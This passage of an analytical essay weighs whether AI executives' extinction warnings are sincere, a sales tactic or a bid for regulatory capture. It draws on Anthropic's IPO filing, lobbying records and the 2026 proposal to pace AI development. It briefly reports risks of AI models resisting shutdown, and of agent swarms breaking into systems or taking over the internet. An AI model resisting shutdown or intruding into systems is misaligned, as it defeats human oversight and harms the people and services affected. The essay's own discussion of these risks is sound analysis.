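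This shows that Amodei was interested in the problem when he had nothing to sell, though none of it is an extinction warning and he was then one of the more optimistic people in the room. His concern had grown by 2017, when he was an employee at OpenAI. Alexander quotes a podcast from that year in which Amodei said he mainly worked on safety, and reports that he feared an arms race between developers. By 2023 he was giving a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. His alarm grew along with his financial stake, but AI also became far more capable over the same ten years, so the dates can't show which of the two made him more alarmed.

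Months before OpenAI was founded, Altman gave a much blunter warning than "lights out for all of us". In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his blog, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human.

However, Altman was not a disinterested observer, since he ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups. At a conference that June, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies", and that he had just invested in a company doing AI safety research (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). Seymour points out that fears like these were part of the justification for founding OpenAI later that year. A warning can help a founder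 attract money and staff before there is any product. Still, Altman had no AI model to advertise in early 2015, and the simplest explanation of the post is that he believed it. His early warning is good evidence against the charge that he was lying, but not against the charge that he profited from a warning he believed.

### Giving up money

It is hard to dismiss a warning as a sales pitch when giving it costs the person money. Alexander's best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander writes that Coxon likely gave up millions too.

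Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were scared, not engaged in elaborate marketing. Zeteo's editors asked whether they would really give up their equity once the share sale brought in billions. The question was fair, because Thomas's trade was hypothetical, while Kokotajlo had faced a real one.

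These cases concern employees, so they don't prove that Altman or Amodei is sincere. But they make it unlikely that the fear is a story the companies tell only to outsiders, since people inside made sacrifices because of it. Alexander also notes that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs a $3 billion AI company. An AI executive can evidently raise money without predicting doom, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain why others predict it.

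### Do the warnings sell anything?

Even the milder charge is true only if the warnings help sell AI. Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular". He also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The companies behind these commercials seem to expect customers to be attracted by help with their work rather than by the danger of extinction.

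The warnings may even have hurt the companies. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* described founders who "seem baffled" when the public takes their predictions at face value. But Axios reported that worries about jobs, electricity costs and data centers had turned many Americans against AI well before extinction became a mainstream subject, so the warnings alone can't explain AI's unpopularity. Separating the effects would require showing the warnings to some people but not others, then comparing how much each group trusted the companies and wanted their products.

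Anthropic's share filing is a more direct test because it addresses investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the filing, published on 26 October 2026, warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, including the possibility that Anthropic's models will develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. An earlier report by The Straits Times (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, listed resistance to being shut down among the dangers. It also noted Anthropic's admissions that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

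The risk factors are better evidence that Anthropic's lawyers considered extinction a disclosable risk than that its executives worry about it. US law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could go wrong, and lawyers have good reason to include anything that a disappointed shareholder might later sue over. The length of the risk section is also a poor guide to how worried the executives are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, showed that Anthropic's section ran to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's, but that of the quantum computing company Quantinuum ran to 50,400.

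The sales pitch is elsewhere in the filing, in the founders' letter to prospective shareholders. They wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and Ortutay observed that the company presents the offering as a step towards reducing the risk. The danger does help to sell the company here, but not in the way Serazio describes. If AI is dangerous, customers and investors have a reason to prefer the careful builder, which is how Anthropic wants them to see it. Amodei made the same appeal at the Security Council when he followed his warning with a claim to the best safety record in the industry. This version of the marketing theory is the most convincing one in Anthropic's case, and it is compatible with the founders being sincere.

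Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. The warnings evidently did not deter investors. It is unclear whether they attracted any, because buyers could also see how fast the company's sales were growing, and may have bought the shares in spite of the risk section or without reading it.

### Warning and building

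Both companies have kept building. Many people see this as the best evidence that the leaders don't mean what they say, since someone who thought a product might kill everyone would stop making it.

The leaders answer that if careful people don't build the technology, careless people will. Seymour summarises this argument, without sympathy, as "the risk is the justification". Tegmark gave a related explanation in 2023, when he wrote that no company could pause alone. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said, speaking for himself, that developers believed their technology could cause extinction and carried on partly because of commercial pressure, according to City AM. People often keep doing profitable things that they believe to be dangerous, so the leaders' decision to keep building is only weak evidence that they are lying. But the argument about careless rivals is suspiciously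 convenient, because it would justify almost anything a company wanted to build. Coxon, who firmly believed in the danger, concluded that the companies were behaving irresponsibly.

Anthropic did eventually slow down a little. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

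That is a tiny effect for a danger that Amodei calls a risk to humanity as a whole. But the test of sincerity is how much the delay hurt Anthropic, and a company can lose a good deal by letting rivals catch up for six weeks, even if the world gains only a few days. The estimate also leaves out whatever the security and alignment work achieves in the meantime. A purely cynical company would have had little reason to accept the delay, unless it valued the reputation for caution that its founders had just promoted to shareholders. Amodei made the announcement eleven days after the offering, when the company already had the money.

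## Are the warnings a bid to shape regulation against rivals?

A company can profit from fear, even without extra sales, if the fear leads governments to pass rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. Alexander calls this the most popular of the cynical theories about the companies' motives. It would be a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to serve themselves rather than the public.

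Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frightened legislature requires every AI developer to hold a licence and pay $20 million a year for safety tests. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a startup with $10 million would have to close. A law requiring developers to monitor how people use their models, or to be able to switch them off, would in effect ban publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone could then download the model and run it outside the developer's control. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives an older example from aviation, in which US airlines gained control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which "in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier" (a major airline).

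Regulatory capture can happen without anyone lying. Economists speak of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and the bootleggers who profited from them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Tegmark would be one of them. A lab leader could be both, sincerely afraid of AI and well placed to profit from its regulation.

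### Altman's licence and LeCun's accusation

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that an American or global agency license the most powerful AI systems and have the power to "take that license away", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Senator Cory Booker said at the hearing that it was "really terrifying" how few companies had so much control over people's lives. Altman replied that only "a relatively small number of providers" would ever make the most powerful models, as Silicon Republic's *What you need to know about the Sam Altman hearing* reported.

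GeekWire reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Six days after the hearing, he and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that companies and open-source projects working below a high threshold of capability should be free of licences and audits. This would exempt a startup that makes small models, but not one trying to catch up with OpenAI, the kind of rival OpenAI had most reason to fear.

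That October, in his exchange with Tegmark on X, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* reported that he expected a "catastrophe" if they succeeded, with a few companies controlling AI and, through it, people's "entire digital diet". To prevent this, he wanted to keep AI platforms open source.

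Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, made a similar charge in the *Australian Financial Review* the same week. He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and that lobbyists were using the fear of extinction to argue for laws that would damage it. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. He denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and argued that governments had to start discussing superintelligence well before it arrived.

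LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama 2 model three months earlier and would have suffered from a law against open models. Ng ran a fund that invested in AI startups. Anyone who discounts Altman's warning because of his commercial interests has to discount these accusations too. But a charge of lobbying is easier to check than a warning about the future, because companies leave a record of what they ask legislators to do.

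### What the companies asked legislators for

If AI companies issued the warnings to shut out rivals, we would expect them to have supported strict laws once legislators began drafting them, and to have opposed exemptions for small developers.

OpenAI mostly pushed for lighter regulation. In September 2022 it sent European officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, while they were considering whether to put general-purpose AI under the strictest rules of the EU's AI Act. *TIME* published the paper in June 2023. *AIs and alignment with human values* quotes an essay saying that OpenAI "was lobbying for reduced regulation" while publicly asking for more government involvement. Eight days after his Senate appearance, Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. The final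 Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with the most computing power and exempts smaller open-source models from some paperwork.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it resembled what Altman had said he wanted. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and submit to outside audits, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Small developers fell below the threshold, though many still feared that the bill would deter Meta from publishing the large models they built on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. That objection is hard to reconcile with the idea that the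 bill was designed to hurt small firms.

By May 2025 Altman had dropped his request for licences. Fortune (2025) reported that he returned to the Senate and stressed that ill-considered regulation must not leave America's AI efforts "slowed down". When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, Altman said "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing "a notable shift in posture" for some of the industry's leaders. A company using fear to obtain licences would not have stopped asking for them just as its competition was growing.

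The record does support a different suspicion about OpenAI, that it calls for regulation in general to win goodwill and a say in policy, then fights each law that would bind it. For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak regulation, or none, and 15 of them named agenda-setting as one of the industry's methods. Extinction warnings could help set the agenda because they shift discussion from products already on sale to future systems. Even so, OpenAI would be using the warnings to escape rules, whereas LeCun accused it of seeking them.

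### Anthropic and the charge of fear-mongering

Anthropic is a better candidate for LeCun's theory because it has supported binding laws, but its support for SB 1047 was lukewarm. In July 2024 it asked legislators to change the bill, including by removing the state's power to enforce the law before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", without quite endorsing it. A company trying to burden its rivals with heavy rules would not have begun by asking legislators to relax them.

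Anthropic fully endorsed a milder California bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and Newsom signed it that month. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

In October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and pointed to the revenue threshold in SB 53.

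The threshold answers Sacks's point about startups, but Anthropic could still have been acting in its own interest. It was already publishing safety plans of the kind the law required, so it had to change little to comply, and any large rival with looser practices would have had to change more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this complaint about Amodei's policies in general. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei supports only the sort of regulation "that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage". By 2025, however, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing safety plans too, so SB 53 can't have given Anthropic a large advantage over its main American competitors.

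Export controls are a stronger example for the critics. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese companies often sell powerful models more cheaply than American ones. Of everything Anthropic has asked governments for, export controls do the most direct damage to competitors. But many American officials also support them on national security grounds, a rationale that doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits.

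Spending on the 2026 elections followed the same pattern as the lobbying. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta financed its own groups to support friendly state candidates. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The larger sums came from donors trying to prevent regulation, and the donors as a whole do not look like a single industry trying to frighten the public into regulating it.

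### The executives who say there is nothing to fear

Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of AI. If extinction warnings helped large incumbents, these executives should be repeating them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was only processing data, and compared the way it works to a microwave oven.

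Meta and Nvidia had commercial reasons not to warn of extinction. Meta was giving its models away, and Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone, would have lost customers under a law that left fewer companies training models. Microsoft is a better test because it was OpenAI's largest investor and stood to gain from licences almost as much as OpenAI did. In May 2023 it endorsed licences for the most capable models while its chief executive was dismissing the fear of superintelligence. Microsoft evidently didn't think it had to warn of extinction to argue for licences, though its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement.

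A defender of the capture theory could claim more narrowly that warnings come from companies whose whole business is building the most advanced closed models. That fits OpenAI and Anthropic. But people who were already worried about AI helped found both companies, so we would expect the same pattern without any plot. The views of researchers outside the companies help distinguish the two explanations, because these researchers gain nothing from a licence and many of them are worried too. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey, mostly of academics without company ties, with results much like those of the earlier surveys.

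### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

The suspicion returned on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing the improvement of AI models because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

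Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements, and governments would try to reach an understanding with China. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Altman agreed within the weekend, saying that companies should coordinate without waiting for legislation and that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reported that Musk and Hassabis also agreed, and said the word "frontier" in Amodei's title "functions like a moat". The AI Daily Brief reported that more than 1,100 employees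 of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI.

Huang dismissed the fears as "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). Castillo and Chan reported that Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

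All three had something to lose. Slower development could mean fewer chip sales for Nvidia, and Trump wanted to keep the American lead. Beijing was responding to an essay that called for both cooperation on safety and continued limits on China's chips, and it objected mostly to the limits. China's minister of state security had recently called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, so the government was not denying that such risks exist.

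### Who would gain from going slower

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because reduced competition harms customers. Before Amodei's essay, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might also forbid a coordinated pause in AI development. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he argued that the risk of an antitrust case may deter labs from working together on safety even when the public would clearly benefit. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill in July 2026 with a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). That exemption might not cover an agreement on how fast to develop AI, which is very different from sharing a warning about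 a cyberattack.

Critics on the left and the right distrusted the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse", and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) said the companies wanted to "form a cartel". If the companies agreed to limit how fast they developed AI, each could spend less without fear of falling behind, and whichever was ahead would probably stay ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was then ahead and preparing to sell shares. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

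Yet the leader also gives up the chance to extend its lead. If the limit binds only the most advanced developers, the ones behind them can close the gap, including Chinese companies outside the agreement. Anthropic's gain therefore depends on how well the limit binds everyone else, which may be part of why Amodei combined it with export controls. In the 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, Amodei already hoped that AI developers could be made to cooperate.

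Jake Gold, a software engineer, proposed a way to test Amodei's motives in *An open letter to Dario* (2026). He said he believed Amodei was sincere and asked him to support a law that would cost Anthropic dearly by requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. The law would make it much harder to profit from an expensive new model, so companies might well build fewer. But someone who fears that terrorists will misuse AI has a good reason to refuse, since nobody can recall published weights. A cynic would refuse too, so a refusal would be weak evidence about Amodei's motives.

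Anthropic's motives are especially hard to read because its strategy treats its own success as good for safety. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company's attempt to set an example for the industry "works better if you are the leading company". On this view, nearly anything that helps Anthropic commercially also helps the world, so a self-interested policy will often be the principled one too. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

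A policy can benefit the company that proposes it and still be right. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in the late 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes. The limits protected the ozone layer anyway. Scientists had measured the damage independently, and governments negotiated the treaty, so nobody had to rely on DuPont's good intentions.

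Amodei's plan relied more on the companies at first. He compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators, and expected badly paid ones to apply for jobs at the company they were inspecting. He called the plan self-regulation, overlooking the essay's call for governments to make other companies admit evaluators. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would cover evaluators, audits and limits on AI that improves itself. Karpf's question about pay suggests a fairer test than Gold's. Governments could choose the evaluators and pay them out of a levy on the companies. A company that wanted honest inspection would have little reason to oppose this, unlike one that wanted a friendly inspector.
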